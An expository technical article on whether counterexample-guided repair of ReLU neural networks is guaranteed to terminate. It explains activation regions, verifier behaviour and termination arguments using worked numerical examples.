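# Does counterexample-guided repair of ReLU networks stop? Termination arguments from finitely many linear regions

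## The repair loop and the linear pieces of a ReLU network

Neural network repair means changing the weights of a trained network until it provably meets a condition on its outputs. The condition has to hold for every input in some set, which is usually infinite, so testing individual inputs can't prove it. A verifier is a program that either proves the condition for the whole set or returns an input where the condition fails. Repair tools often run a verifier in a loop. They verify the network, store the failing input, change the weights until the network behaves correctly at every stored input, and verify again. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, call this counterexample-guided repair, and this section calls it the "repair loop" for short.

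In *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) tried an early form of the repair loop on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They gave up after several days, while the verifier was still working on the network produced by the third change of weights. Their run shows how slow one verification can be, but leaves open whether the loop would eventually have stopped.

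A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces because the ReLU is itself piecewise linear. This suggests a simple argument that the repair loop must stop. If finitely many pieces can produce only finitely many different failures, and each iteration removes one, then the loop eventually removes them all. Whether this argument holds depends on what exactly the pieces are and what the loop does to them.

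### The pieces

A ReLU network computes its output in layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called its bias, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), to the result z. The output layer takes one more weighted sum and applies no ReLU. The letter θ stands for all the weights and biases, and "the weights" usually means both.

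Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), draw a network small enough to write out in full. It has one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = −max(0, 2x + 8) + 5·max(0, −3x − 7) + 2

The first neuron is on (has a positive sum) to the right of x = −4, and the second is on to the left of x = −7/3. These two points are the kinks of the function. Between them the ReLUs do nothing interesting, and f is a straight line:

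| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < −4 | off | on | −15x − 33 |
| −4 < x < −7/3 | on | on | −17x − 41 |
| x > −7/3 | on | off | −2x − 6 |

The slope jumps at each kink, but the function is continuous because the formulas on either side both give 27 at x = −4 and −4/3 at x = −7/3.

An activation pattern lists which neurons are on and which are off at an input, and an activation region is the set of inputs that share a pattern. The little network has three activation regions, one per row of the table. The fourth possible pattern, with both neurons off, never occurs because no input is both at most −4 and at least −7/3. With N hidden neurons there are at most 2^N patterns, since each neuron has two states, and so at most 2^N activation regions. The bound is crude because many patterns can never occur, as *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020)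 also observes, but in the worst case the number of regions does grow exponentially with depth.

In higher dimensions the intervals become convex regions (regions without dents) with flat sides. For a fixed activation pattern, the first layer's sums are affine functions of the input x, meaning linear plus a constant. A neuron that is on passes its sum along unchanged, and one that is off passes along zero, so the second layer's sums are also affine in x. The same holds for every later layer and for the output. Requiring a given neuron to be on, or off, is therefore a single linear inequality in x, which keeps the inputs on one side of a flat boundary. The N inequalities together define a convex region with flat sides. This region may be unbounded, like two of the three intervals above. Intersecting it with a bounded convex input set with flat sides gives a bounded region, called a convex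 polytope.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first layer's sums are x, y and −y, and the network computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). In the pattern where the first two neurons of each layer are on and the third is off, the first layer requires x > 0 and y > 0. The second layer's first neuron has the sum y − x, which adds the condition y > x. The region is therefore the wedge 0 < x < y, where the output is −x. Of the 64 possible patterns for six neurons, seven occur, five on regions with positive area and two only on rays or lines.

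That network has only three different output formulas, though: 0, −x and −y. A linear region is a largest connected set of inputs on which the network is one affine function. This network has three linear regions, because the formula −y holds on three neighbouring activation regions. Together, those three activation regions span 225 degrees clockwise from the diagonal x = y to the negative x-axis, so the linear region they form is not convex. Similarly, changing the output weight 5 to zero in the one-input network would remove the kink at −7/3 and merge two activation regions into one linear region.

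Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, say that the literature often conflates linear regions with activation regions. They prove that a network never has more linear regions than activation regions, and that each linear region is, up to its boundary, a union of activation regions. For typical weights the two counts are close. Stargalla and colleagues find six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use, some of which do not require a region to be connected. They also show that activation regions are the most numerous of the six kinds. There are at most 2^N activation regions, so the number of regions is finite under every definition. The choice of definition does matter for arguments about corners, which need convex pieces, so activation regions are the safe choice there. The boundary of an activation region can be included in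 it, because f is continuous and the affine formula still holds there.

A vertex is a corner of the part of a region that lies inside the input set. If the one-input network takes inputs from −5 to 0, its vertices are the ends of the interval, −5 and 0, and the two kinks, −4 and −7/3.

### What the verifier looks for

A specification consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the outputs on all of them must meet. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, take five numbers describing the position and speed of two aircraft and score five pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. One ACAS Xu specification covers the inputs with a distance of at least 55,947.691, an own speed of at least 1,145 and an intruder's speed of at most 60, in the system's units. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500. Another covers the same inputs and requires that "clear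 of conflict" never have the highest score.

*SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) turns such conditions into a satisfaction function g(θ, x), a single number that is non-negative exactly when the output at x, under the weights θ, meets the condition. If y₁ is the score for "clear of conflict", the ceiling of 1,500 becomes g = 1500 − y₁. The other condition becomes g = max(y₂, …, y₅) − y₁, which is negative only when y₁ exceeds all the other scores. An "and" between conditions becomes a minimum, and an "or" becomes a maximum.

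A counterexample is an input in the specified set at which g is negative. Zavatteri and colleagues require their small network to give an output of at most 0 for every input x ≤ 0, so g(θ, x) = −f(x). The input −3 is a counterexample, with output 10. There is no worst counterexample, because the output grows without limit as x falls, so it helps to keep the inputs between −5 and 0. On that interval, every x below −41/17 (about −2.41) is a counterexample. There are still infinitely many, but the worst is now x = −5, where the output is 42 and g is −42.

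Verifiers differ in which counterexample they return. All those considered here are complete, meaning that they find a counterexample if one exists. An early-exit verifier returns the first one it finds, which in the example could be any input below −41/17, such as −3. An optimal verifier returns the most-violating counterexample, an input with the lowest g, which is −5 in the example.

Most tools are early-exit verifiers, because verification began as a yes-or-no question and a search can stop once the answer is no. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (Strong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a tool can find the worst case by bisection, repeatedly checking whether any output exceeds a threshold. Because these calls take a lot of computation and overlap heavily, Strong, Wu and colleagues instead built the optimisation into the search of an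 existing verifier, Marabou. Boetius and colleagues compared early-exit verifiers with optimal ones, which find the worst case, on ACAS Xu networks and a handwritten-digit recognition network. The optimal verifier more often led to repair in fewer rounds, but its extra work usually made repair slower overall.

### The loop as an algorithm

Let X be the input set, and let J(θ) measure how undesirable a set of weights is apart from the specification. J may be the loss on the training data, as in SpecRepair, or the distance from the old weights, as Goldberger and colleagues chose (the sum of all the changes in weight, say, or the largest single change). The full repair problem is then:

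minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X

This has one constraint for each of infinitely many inputs. The loop replaces them with a short list that grows:

1. Start with an empty store and with weights θ₀ that minimise J with no constraints at all. If J is the distance from the old weights, θ₀ is simply the old network.
2. Verify: find an input x in X at which g(θ, x) is lowest for the current weights θ.
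3. If that lowest value is non-negative, stop and return θ.
4. Otherwise add the input to the store, so that the store holds x₁, …, xₙ.
5. Removal step: choose new weights that minimise J(θ) subject to g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, n. Go back to step 2.

A round is one verification call and the removal step that follows it. The loop terminates if, after finitely many rounds, it reaches a network that the verifier proves correct. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues cap their tool at a fixed number of repair steps, which stops the program but is not termination in this sense. With an early-exit verifier, step 2 may return any counterexample, and the other steps stay the same. Some variants make step 5 stricter by requiring g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ ε for a fixed positive ε, called a margin.

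If only the output bias c of the small network may change, the repair problem has one variable. The bias starts at 2, and J is |c − 2|. An optimal verifier returns x = −5, where the output is 42, so the removal step has to lower c by 42, to −40. The output is then 0 at −5 and lower everywhere else in the interval, so the next verification succeeds. An early-exit verifier might return x = −3 instead. The removal step would then lower c by only 10, leaving an output of 32 at −5, and the loop would need at least one more round.

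Boetius and colleagues prove that if the loop stops, it returns a minimiser of the full repair problem. The final verification found no negative g anywhere in X, so the final weights satisfy all infinitely many constraints. These weights also minimise J among all weights that satisfy the stored constraints. Any weights that satisfy the full set of constraints also satisfy the stored ones, so they cannot have a lower J.

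The same reasoning works if the removal step finds only a local minimiser, in which case the result is a local minimiser of the full problem. It depends only on the verifier's last answer being a proof, not on which counterexamples the verifier returned earlier, so the guarantee also holds for early-exit verifiers. It does assume that the removal step solves its own problem exactly. SpecRepair's removal step adds a penalty to the training loss for each violated counterexample and trains further, which in general does not guarantee an exact solution. A proof at the end would still show that the network is correct, but it might not be the best correct network.

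The open question is whether the loop stops when some weights satisfy the specification. If none do, the loop cannot find a repair.

### Why it seems that the loop must stop

The repair loop comes from a method for writing computer programs automatically, in which a checker supplies inputs on which the current candidate program fails. If a program has only finitely many possible inputs, the loop must stop, because no failing input can come up twice. Boetius and colleagues note that this proof does not carry over to networks, which have infinitely many possible inputs. Zavatteri and colleagues acknowledge that their own version of the loop could run forever, but argue that it stops with high probability because learning a network of a given size takes only finitely many samples. This argument seems weak, because results of that kind concern random samples and guarantee a small error, whereas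 a verifier picks its counterexamples deliberately and a proof allows no error.

The finite-regions argument is an attempt to recover the easy proof. In its simplest form, it starts from the fact that a ReLU network has finitely many regions. The satisfaction function is affine on each one, and an affine function on a polytope is lowest at a corner. There are finitely many corners, so there are finitely many possible counterexamples. Once an input is in the store, every later removal step keeps g non-negative at that input, so it can never be a counterexample again. Each round uses up one corner, so the loop stops.

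The part about the store is sound, given that the removal step meets its constraints. The rest contains three separate claims:

- The worst input is a vertex.
- For given weights, the set of vertices is finite.
- The set of vertices stays the same from round to round.

The worst input is guaranteed to be a vertex if the input set is a bounded polytope, the verifier is optimal and returns a vertex when several inputs tie for the lowest g, and the satisfaction function is affine in the outputs. The ceiling of 1,500 is affine in the outputs, but the rule about the highest score is not. A maximum of several affine functions can be lowest in the middle of a region, as max(x, −x) is at 0 on the interval from −1 to 1. This is easy to fix, because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a), so a maximum is one more ReLU neuron, and if its kink counts as a region boundary too, the low point becomes a vertex. No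 such fix exists for an early-exit verifier, which in the small network can return −3, −3.1, −3.14 and so on, none of which is a vertex.

People are right to be confident that a ReLU network has finitely many linear regions and corners for fixed weights. A network with N ReLUs has at most 2^N activation regions, and each is a polytope defined by finitely many linear inequalities, so it has finitely many corners.

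The argument assumes that the vertices stay fixed, but only some of them do. The corners of the input set do not depend on the weights, and a linear model has no other vertices, so for a linear model the loop does stop. Kinks, however, depend on the weights. Take the small network again, but change the output weight 5 to −5 and the output bias from 2 to 4. The function now rises up to the kink at −7/3 and falls after it, so the worst input is at the kink, inside the interval, with an output of 2/3. Suppose the removal step may change the second neuron's bias and moves it from −7 to −6.5. The output at −7/3 drops to −11/6, which fixes the stored counterexample. But a second neuron with bias b has its kink at b/3, so the kink moves to −13/6, where the output is 1/3. This is the new worst input, and it was not a vertex in the previous round.

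The argument needs one finite set that contains the worst input for all the weights the loop visits. The geometry gives a finite set for each choice of weights, but over infinitely many rounds the union of those sets can be infinite. The argument works if the allowed weight changes leave every region where it was, a case called fixed regions. Changing only the output bias, as above, is an example. Boetius and colleagues describe the same difficulty when they explain that their proof for linear models does not extend to networks because the minimiser can lie anywhere inside the input set and may move when the weights change. They left open whether the loop terminates for networks with bounded input sets.

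## Why every single round is a finite computation

The weights do not change while the verifier runs, so the activation regions do not change either, and the finite-regions argument is sound for this step. In the removal step the weights are the unknowns, which makes the problem harder, but an exact solver still finishes after finitely many operations.

### One linear program per pattern

With the weights fixed, g is affine on the polytope of each activation pattern, as long as N also counts the extra neurons for any maximum in the specification. Finding the lowest g on a polytope is then a linear program, since it minimises a linear function under linear inequalities. The simplex method solves it in finitely many steps if it follows a rule that prevents cycling. A verifier could therefore solve one linear program for each of the 2^N patterns and keep the lowest result.

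For the one-input network f from the previous section, with inputs between −5 and 0, this takes four programs:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs | Lowest g | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | −5 to −4 | −42 | x = −5 |
| on | on | −4 to −7/3 | −27 | x = −4 |
| on | off | −7/3 to 0 | 4/3 | x = −7/3 |
| off | off | none | no solution | – |

The lowest value is −42, at x = −5, the same worst input found before. The last program has no feasible point, which the simplex method also detects.

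Larger networks can have too many activation patterns to check one by one. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and therefore up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Practical verifiers try to check many patterns at once and go through the full list only if necessary.

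### Splitting neurons

Reluplex represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, the neuron's input sum z and its output y, and temporarily allows them to violate y = max(0, z). The simplex method first finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints. If some pair still violates the ReLU equation, Reluplex corrects one of its two variables. If the correction breaks a linear constraint, which it may, the simplex method has to run again.

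This back-and-forth need not converge, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) points out. Reluplex therefore counts the corrections to each pair, and when a pair's count reaches five, it splits the problem into two copies. One copy gets the constraint z ≤ 0, which makes y zero, and the other gets z ≥ 0, which makes y equal to z. In both copies the ReLU becomes a linear constraint.

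Case splitting ends because no path through the search splits the same neuron twice. The search splits a neuron only if its input sum could still have either sign, and the split fixes that sign. A path therefore contains at most N splits, one for each ReLU neuron, and the search tree has at most 2^N leaves, each of which is an ordinary linear program. The work between splits is also finite, because each neuron's input-output pair allows only a few corrections and each run of the simplex method stops.

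On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex needed far fewer splits than the worst case. Proving the upper bound on the "clear of conflict" score for 41 networks took 1,522,384 splits, or about 37,000 per network. The deepest path averaged 47 splits, out of a possible 300. Katz and colleagues often saw that splitting about a tenth of the neurons tightened the bounds enough to fix the states of all the others. Reluplex timed out on four more networks. The termination proof also covers those four, but it gives no useful estimate of how long they would have taken. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas the program used floating-point numbers for speed. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error but say that this does not guarantee correct answers.

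Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex is a special case of branch and bound. A branch-and-bound verifier uses a simplified version of the network to compute a lower bound on g for each subproblem. It discards the subproblem if the bound rules out a counterexample and splits it otherwise. A common simplification handles a neuron whose sum lies between l < 0 and u > 0 by allowing any point in the triangle between the ReLU's graph and the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Once a split fixes the neuron as on or off, the triangle shrinks to a line and the simplification is exact for that neuron. After at most N splits, a subproblem has every neuron fixed, so the simplification is exact for the whole network and the lower bound equals the true minimum on that piece.

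The algorithm of Bunel and colleagues stops as soon as its lower and upper bounds on the overall minimum differ by less than a small ε. An optimal verifier built this way returns an input whose g is within ε of the minimum, which may not be a corner.

### Splitting the input box

Branch and bound can also split the set of inputs. The simplest version that Bunel and colleagues tested cuts the input box in half across its longest side and computes new bounds on each half. They found input splitting highly effective on small problems with few inputs, but often inadequate for large networks. Loops like the repair loop also use input splitting. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers one counterexample-guided training run for a Lyapunov certificate, a function that proves a controlled system stable, in which 491 of the 680 verification queries needed input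 splitting.

Neuron splitting runs out of neurons, but an interval can be halved for ever. Suppose the inputs run from 0 to 1 and

g(x) = 2·max(0, x − 1/3) − max(0, 2x − 2/3)

The two terms are always equal, so g is zero everywhere and the condition g ≥ 0 holds with equality. The triangle relaxation treats the two neurons separately and so loses the cancellation. On the whole interval it gives a lower bound of −4/9, which is inconclusive. Halving the interval gives −2/9 on the half from 0 to 1/2, and halving again gives −1/9 on the piece from 1/4 to 1/2. Repeated halving never cuts at 1/3, so one piece always has 1/3 in its interior. The bound on that piece is −4w/9, where w is its width, so it approaches zero but never reaches it. Neuron splitting solves the same problem with at most four linear programs.

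If g were larger by 0.001 everywhere, nine halvings would be enough, and with 0.000001 it would take nineteen. The number depends on how close the lowest value of g is to zero, and N does not bound it. The search also ends if the lowest value is negative, since a small enough box around the worst input contains only counterexamples. It can run forever only if the lowest value is exactly zero. A removal step tends to produce this case because it changes the weights as little as it can, which often leaves g at exactly zero at a stored input, as the bias change in the previous section did at x = −5.

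Tools handle this by weakening their guarantees. The verifier in *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) always stops because it may return any input at which the condition holds by no more than a small δ, even if that input is not a real counterexample. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading verifier that splits the input box whenever its bounds are inconclusive. The paper's example code sets a time limit and lists "unknown" as a possible answer alongside "verified" and "falsified". An "unknown" gives the repair loop neither a proof nor a counterexample to store, so the loop as defined above needs a verifier that splits neurons or otherwise guarantees an answer.

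### The removal step

The removal step searches for weights using a finite list of stored inputs x₁, …, xₙ. Any choice of weights gives each stored input an activation pattern, so there are at most 2^(nN) combinations of patterns. Each combination corresponds to one piece of the weight space, so the weight space, like the input space, divides into finitely many pieces.

When the weights are the unknowns, the pieces need not be linear. Take a network with one hidden neuron and no biases, which computes v·max(0, w·x), and suppose the stored input is x = 1 and the output there must be at least 2. If w is negative or zero, the output is 0 and the condition fails. If w is positive, the condition is v·w ≥ 2. Because v and w are multiplied together, the boundary of the allowed set is a hyperbola, and no linear program describes the set. If the old weights were both zero and J is the distance from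 them, the best new weights are v = w = √2, which a computer can't store exactly as a floating-point number. Deeper networks have longer products. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers and an output layer, so g can contain products of seven weights.

A classical theorem by Alfred Tarski gives an algorithm that decides, in finitely many steps, whether a finite list of polynomial inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. The same algorithm can find the lowest value of J if J is also made of polynomial pieces, such as the distance from the old weights or a squared-error loss. The theorem does not directly cover a cross-entropy loss, which contains logarithms. Training losses may also have no minimum, because they can keep decreasing as the weights grow. The distance from the old weights has a minimum whenever any weights satisfy the stored constraints. If none do, an exact solver reports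 this, which proves that the full specification has no repair either.

A single hidden layer allows a more practical exact method. The output is a constant plus a sum of terms v·max(0, w·x + b), and one can move the size of v into w and b so that v is only +1 or −1. One then tries every choice of signs and, for each neuron, every way a flat boundary can split the listed inputs into those that turn it on and those that leave it off. Once these choices are fixed, the output at each listed input is linear in the remaining unknowns. With a convex loss, each case is a convex problem that standard methods solve, and the best result over all cases is the true optimum. Arora and colleagues gave an exact training algorithm of this kind in 2018. Boob, Dey and Lan (2018), in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network*, note that one-hidden-layer training takes polynomial time when the number of network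 inputs is constant. In a removal step, the list must include the training inputs as well as the stored counterexamples. The method suits a J that depends only on the network's outputs, not one that depends on distance from the old weights, because moving the size of v into w and b changes that distance.

The method fails with a second hidden layer because rescaling no longer removes all the products. Boob and colleagues prove that training is NP-hard even for a network with two ReLUs in the first hidden layer and one in the second, where the problem is to decide whether any weights reproduce a given list of 0/1 labels. They also show that when the number of network inputs is fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the length of the list. This is somewhat reassuring for the repair loop, where the number of inputs stays fixed while the list of counterexamples grows, but the result concerns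 a very small network.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) traces the difficulty to the products of weights. Verifying a network without ReLUs takes one linear program when its weights are fixed. If the weights can vary within narrow intervals, deciding whether some choice of them leads to a forbidden output is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, the problem that defines the complexity class ∃ℝ. The proof uses a single fixed input, so it effectively describes a removal step with one stored counterexample, although it requires two connections to share a weight. Training a ReLU network is complete for the same class.

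Repair tools such as SpecRepair avoid exact solvers. The removal step can be solved by a finite computation, but that doesn't guarantee that a tool using gradient descent will finish it.

### Deciding whether a repair exists

Tarski's theorem also implies that an algorithm can always decide whether a repair exists, even though the specification covers infinitely many inputs. In Wurm's definition, a repair problem consists of a network, linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, a set of allowed weights, and a number k of weights that may change. The task is to decide whether some allowed change makes the outputs correct for every specified input. This question has the form "there exist weights such that for all inputs …", followed by polynomial inequalities. Tarski's algorithm decides any statement of this kind about the real numbers, however many times it alternates between "there exist"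 and "for all". The algorithm would be far too slow for a network of practical size.

Wurm places the problem with real-valued weights in ∃∀ℝ, the class of questions with exactly this one alternation. If the changed weights must come from a finite grid of rational numbers, the problem lies in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₂ᵖ. Roughly, one guesses the new weights and then verifies the resulting network, which is itself a hard problem. Both results are upper bounds. Wurm conjectures, but does not prove, that repair is complete for these classes, meaning as hard as any problem in them. Verification gives a lower bound, because repair with k = 0 allows no changes and is just verification.

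Wurm notes that repair tools search over continuous weights and then round them to a grid. A specification may have a repair with real weights but none on the grid, and rounding can undo a repair that the verifier has already proved correct.

Whether a repair exists is decidable, but that does not guarantee that the repair loop stops. Tarski's algorithm treats the inputs as unknowns in a formula and needs no list of counterexamples, whereas the loop gets information about the specification one input at a time. The loop can therefore approach a repair forever without reaching it, even when an algorithm can prove that a repair exists.

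The bounds in this section limit the work within each round but not the number of rounds. The bound of 2^N linear programs applies to one choice of weights, and the next verification can require another 2^N. The bound of 2^(nN) pieces in the removal step applies to a store of n counterexamples, and it grows with every round.

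## Why the loop stops when the worst input is always a corner of the input set

To bound the number of rounds, we need a finite list of inputs that contains every counterexample the loop could find, whatever the weights become. For some models, the corners of the input set form such a list. They depend only on the specification, so retraining does not change them.

### The finite-candidate lemma

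Let C be a finite set of inputs, chosen before the loop starts, and let |C| be the number of inputs in it. Suppose that two conditions hold in every round:

- If the current network violates the specification, the verifier returns a counterexample from C.
- The removal step finds weights with g ≥ 0 at every stored counterexample.

The loop then ends within |C| + 1 verification calls.

As the first section showed, a stored input can never be a counterexample again. Each failed verification therefore adds a new member of C to the store, which can happen at most |C| times. Once the store contains all of C, the next repair makes g non-negative on C, so by the first condition the network meets the specification and the next verification call proves it. The loop ends early if no weights satisfy the stored constraints, because then no repair exists.

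A linear model on an interval can reach the bound. Suppose the model is ax + b, x ranges from −1 to 1, and the output must be at least 0, so g = ax + b. The weights start at a = 0.2 and b = −1, and J is the squared distance from these values.

1. The worst input is x = −1, where g is −1.2. The nearest weights with g ≥ 0 there are a = b = −0.4.
2. The worst input is now x = 1, where g is −0.8. The nearest weights that satisfy both constraints are a = b = 0.
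3. The output is 0 everywhere, so the verification succeeds.

The interval has two corners, and the loop made three calls.

The proof doesn't depend on linear regions, on J, or on the verifier returning the worst member of C. C also doesn't have to consist of corners of the input set. For example, if only the last layer's weights change, C can consist of the corners of the network's linear regions.

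### The same argument in program synthesis

The lemma generalises a termination proof in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006). In their system, a programmer writes a program with holes in it and a slow but correct version that serves as the specification. The system looks for constants to fill the holes so that the two programs agree on every input. One solver finds constants that work for the stored inputs, and another looks for an input on which the completed program is still wrong. An m-bit input has 2^m possible values, so the loop stops, at the latest, once all of them have appeared as counterexamples. Here the lemma's set C is the set of all inputs.

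This bound is far too large to be a useful estimate of the running time. In the largest test by Solar-Lezama and colleagues, the system filled in lookup tables of 32,768 bits for one round of the AES cipher. The input was a 128-bit block and a 128-bit key, so there were 2^256 possible inputs, or about 10^77. The loop stopped after 655 iterations and about an hour. Across their smaller benchmarks, the number of iterations grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown bits and did not depend on the number of possible inputs.

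The proof does not carry over to real-valued inputs, because the loop cannot exhaust an infinite set. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) proves termination for a more general loop of this kind when the inputs come from a finite domain, and notes that the guarantee already fails for integer inputs.

Another way to get a finite bound is to count candidate programs instead of inputs. Jha and Seshia (2014) point out in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that the loop must stop if there are finitely many candidates, since each failure rules out at least the current one. Real-valued weights allow infinitely many candidates, and *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) confirms that termination is not guaranteed when the candidate set is infinite. Networks with real inputs and real weights have infinitely many inputs and candidates, so a finite C has to come from the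 shape of g.

### Models that are linear in the input

Theorem 4.3 of Boetius and colleagues covers the case where g is linear in x, possibly plus a constant, and the input set X is a closed convex polytope. Each verification is then a linear program with a solution at one of X's corners, whatever the weights. The set C of corners is finite, so the loop stops.

The theorem holds for any J and applies to linear regression, linear support vector machines, and deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLUs. A deep linear network with one neuron per layer computes something like v·(w·x + b) + c, which is linear in x but not in the weights. The nonlinearity in the weights makes the removal step harder but does not affect the bound on the number of rounds.

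The proof has a small gap. Boetius and colleagues treat the verifier's answer as a corner, which it is if the lowest point is unique or if the verifier uses the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner. But if g is equally low along a whole edge, another solver may return a point in the middle of that edge.

This can happen in the model ax + b from above if it starts at a = 0 and b = −1. The output is then −1 everywhere, so every input is equally bad and the verifier may return x = 0.5. The nearest weights that fix this input are a = 0.4 and b = −0.2. Now the worst input is x = −1, where g is −0.6. Fixing both inputs gives a = b = 0, and the third call succeeds. The loop stopped, but 0.5 is not a corner, and the verifier could have returned any other point of the interval, so no finite C chosen in advance contains every input it might return.

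Counting faces instead of corners closes the gap. The faces of a polytope are its corners, edges, sides and so on, up to the polytope itself. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 sides, which together with the cube itself make 27 faces. Every point of a polytope lies in the interior of exactly one face, where the interior of a corner is the corner itself.

Suppose the verifier returns a point x in the interior of a face F. Then g must be constant on F, because if it sloped in some direction along F, a small step the other way would give a lower value. If the verifier returns another point y in the interior of F in a later round, the same reasoning shows that g is constant on F under the new weights, so g has the same value at y as at x. The store contains x, so that value is non-negative, and the loop stops. Each face therefore supplies at most one counterexample.

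Counting faces instead of corners raises the limit on failed verifications. A box with n inputs has 2^n corners and 3^n faces, so for five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, the limit rises from 32 to 243.

The argument also requires X to have flat sides. If X is a ball, a linear model has its worst input on the surface, and any of the infinitely many surface points can be the worst one for some weights. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) shows that the same loop, applied to general convex problems, converges to an optimal solution if the worst-case analysis is exact. Convergence does not guarantee termination, because the loop may keep getting closer to a solution without reaching it.

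### Single neurons

The loop stops for a single ReLU neuron, even though the neuron's kink moves when the weights change. Theorem 4.4 of Boetius and colleagues proves that the loop stops for any g that is continuous and element-wise monotone, on an input set that is a box. Element-wise monotone means that if all inputs but one stay fixed, g either never rises or never falls as the remaining input increases. The direction may depend on the values of the other inputs. For example, the product x₁·x₂ rises with x₁ when x₂ is positive and falls when x₂ is negative. Single ReLU and sigmoid neurons meet these conditions, and so does a linear classifier, which is one sigmoid neuron.

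Boetius and colleagues show that some corner is always among the worst inputs by starting from any worst input and moving to a corner one coordinate at a time. Along the first coordinate, g does not rise in at least one of the two directions, so they move that way until they reach the side of the box. They then fix that coordinate and repeat with the next, reaching a corner after n coordinates. The value of g never rises along the way and was already at its minimum, so the corner is also a worst input. In practice, this takes only two evaluations of g per coordinate, one at each end.

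Suppose the network is a single neuron, max(0, 4x − 1), with x between 0 and 1, and its output must be at most 1. The kink is at x = 1/4, and the worst input is x = 1, where the output is 3. If the removal step may change both the weight and the bias and makes the smallest change in squared distance, it lowers each by 1, which gives max(0, 3x − 2). The kink moves to x = 2/3, but the worst input is still x = 1, where the output is now exactly 1, so the next verification succeeds. A single neuron's output never rises and then falls, so its largest value is always reached at an endpoint, wherever the kink is. A function that does rise and then fall, like the one in the first section whose worst input was at the kink, needs at least two neurons.

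The theorem assumes that the verifier returns a corner when several inputs tie for worst. Boetius and colleagues call this assumption weak, because the walk turns any worst input into a corner. But the theorem is false without it, as an example (not one of theirs) shows. A neuron max(0, wx + b) on the interval from 0 to 1 must output at least 1, so g = max(0, wx + b) − 1. J is the output at x = 0, so the removal step favors parameters that give a low output there. The starting values are w = 2 and b = −1.

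The neuron is off from 0 to 1/2, and g is −1 there. Suppose the verifier returns 1/2. The removal step can leave b at −1, where J has its minimum of 0, and raise w to 4. The neuron is now off from 0 to 1/4, and if the verifier returns 1/4, the removal step raises w to 8. w can keep doubling in every round forever, although w = 0 and b = 1 would satisfy the specification. A verifier that breaks ties in favor of corners returns x = 0 in the first round, which forces b to be at least 1, and the loop ends after at most three calls. Counting faces does not help here, because all the returned points lie inside the interval but g is flat on only part of it.

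The argument for element-wise monotone functions also needs the input set to be a box. On the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the function g = −x₁·x₂ is element-wise monotone and equals 0 at all three corners, but it is −1/4 at the midpoint of the long side. A single neuron, however, has a worst input at a corner of any polytope. Its output depends only on w·x + b and never falls as that sum rises. The sum reaches its lowest and highest values at corners, so the output does too.

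### A broader condition

Boetius and colleagues do not mention concave functions, but the lemma also covers them. A function g is concave in x if its value at any point of a line segment is at least the matching weighted average of its values at the two ends. In one dimension, this means the graph never bends upwards.

A concave g on a polytope always has its lowest value at a corner. Every point x of the polytope is a weighted average of the corners v₁, …, vₖ, with non-negative weights λ₁, …, λₖ that add up to 1. Concavity gives

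g(θ, x) ≥ λ₁·g(θ, v₁) + … + λₖ·g(θ, vₖ) ≥ min g(θ, vᵢ)

so no input is worse than the worst corner. If g is concave in x for all the weights the loop may visit, the lemma applies with the corners as C, provided that the verifier returns a corner when there is a tie.

ReLU networks with any number of neurons and layers can meet this condition. An input-convex network is a ReLU network whose weights after the first layer are all non-negative. Its biases and first-layer weights can take any value. Each neuron in the first layer is a convex function of the input. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is the maximum of a convex function and 0, so the output f(x) is convex in x. If the specification requires f(x) ≤ c, then g = c − f(x) is concave. The removal step has to keep the later weights non-negative, but it can otherwise move the regions freely.

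To get an input-convex network from the small one in the first section, it's enough to change the sign of one output weight:

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 8) + 5·max(0, −3x − 7) + 2

On the interval from −5 to 0, the output is 42 at the left end, 27 and 16/3 at the kinks, and 10 at the right end. If the output must be at most 20, the worst input is −5, and after any allowed change of weights it will be either −5 or 0, so the loop needs at most three verification calls. This argument doesn't apply if the output must instead be at least 6, because the worst input is then the kink at −7/3, which moves when the second neuron's weight or bias changes.

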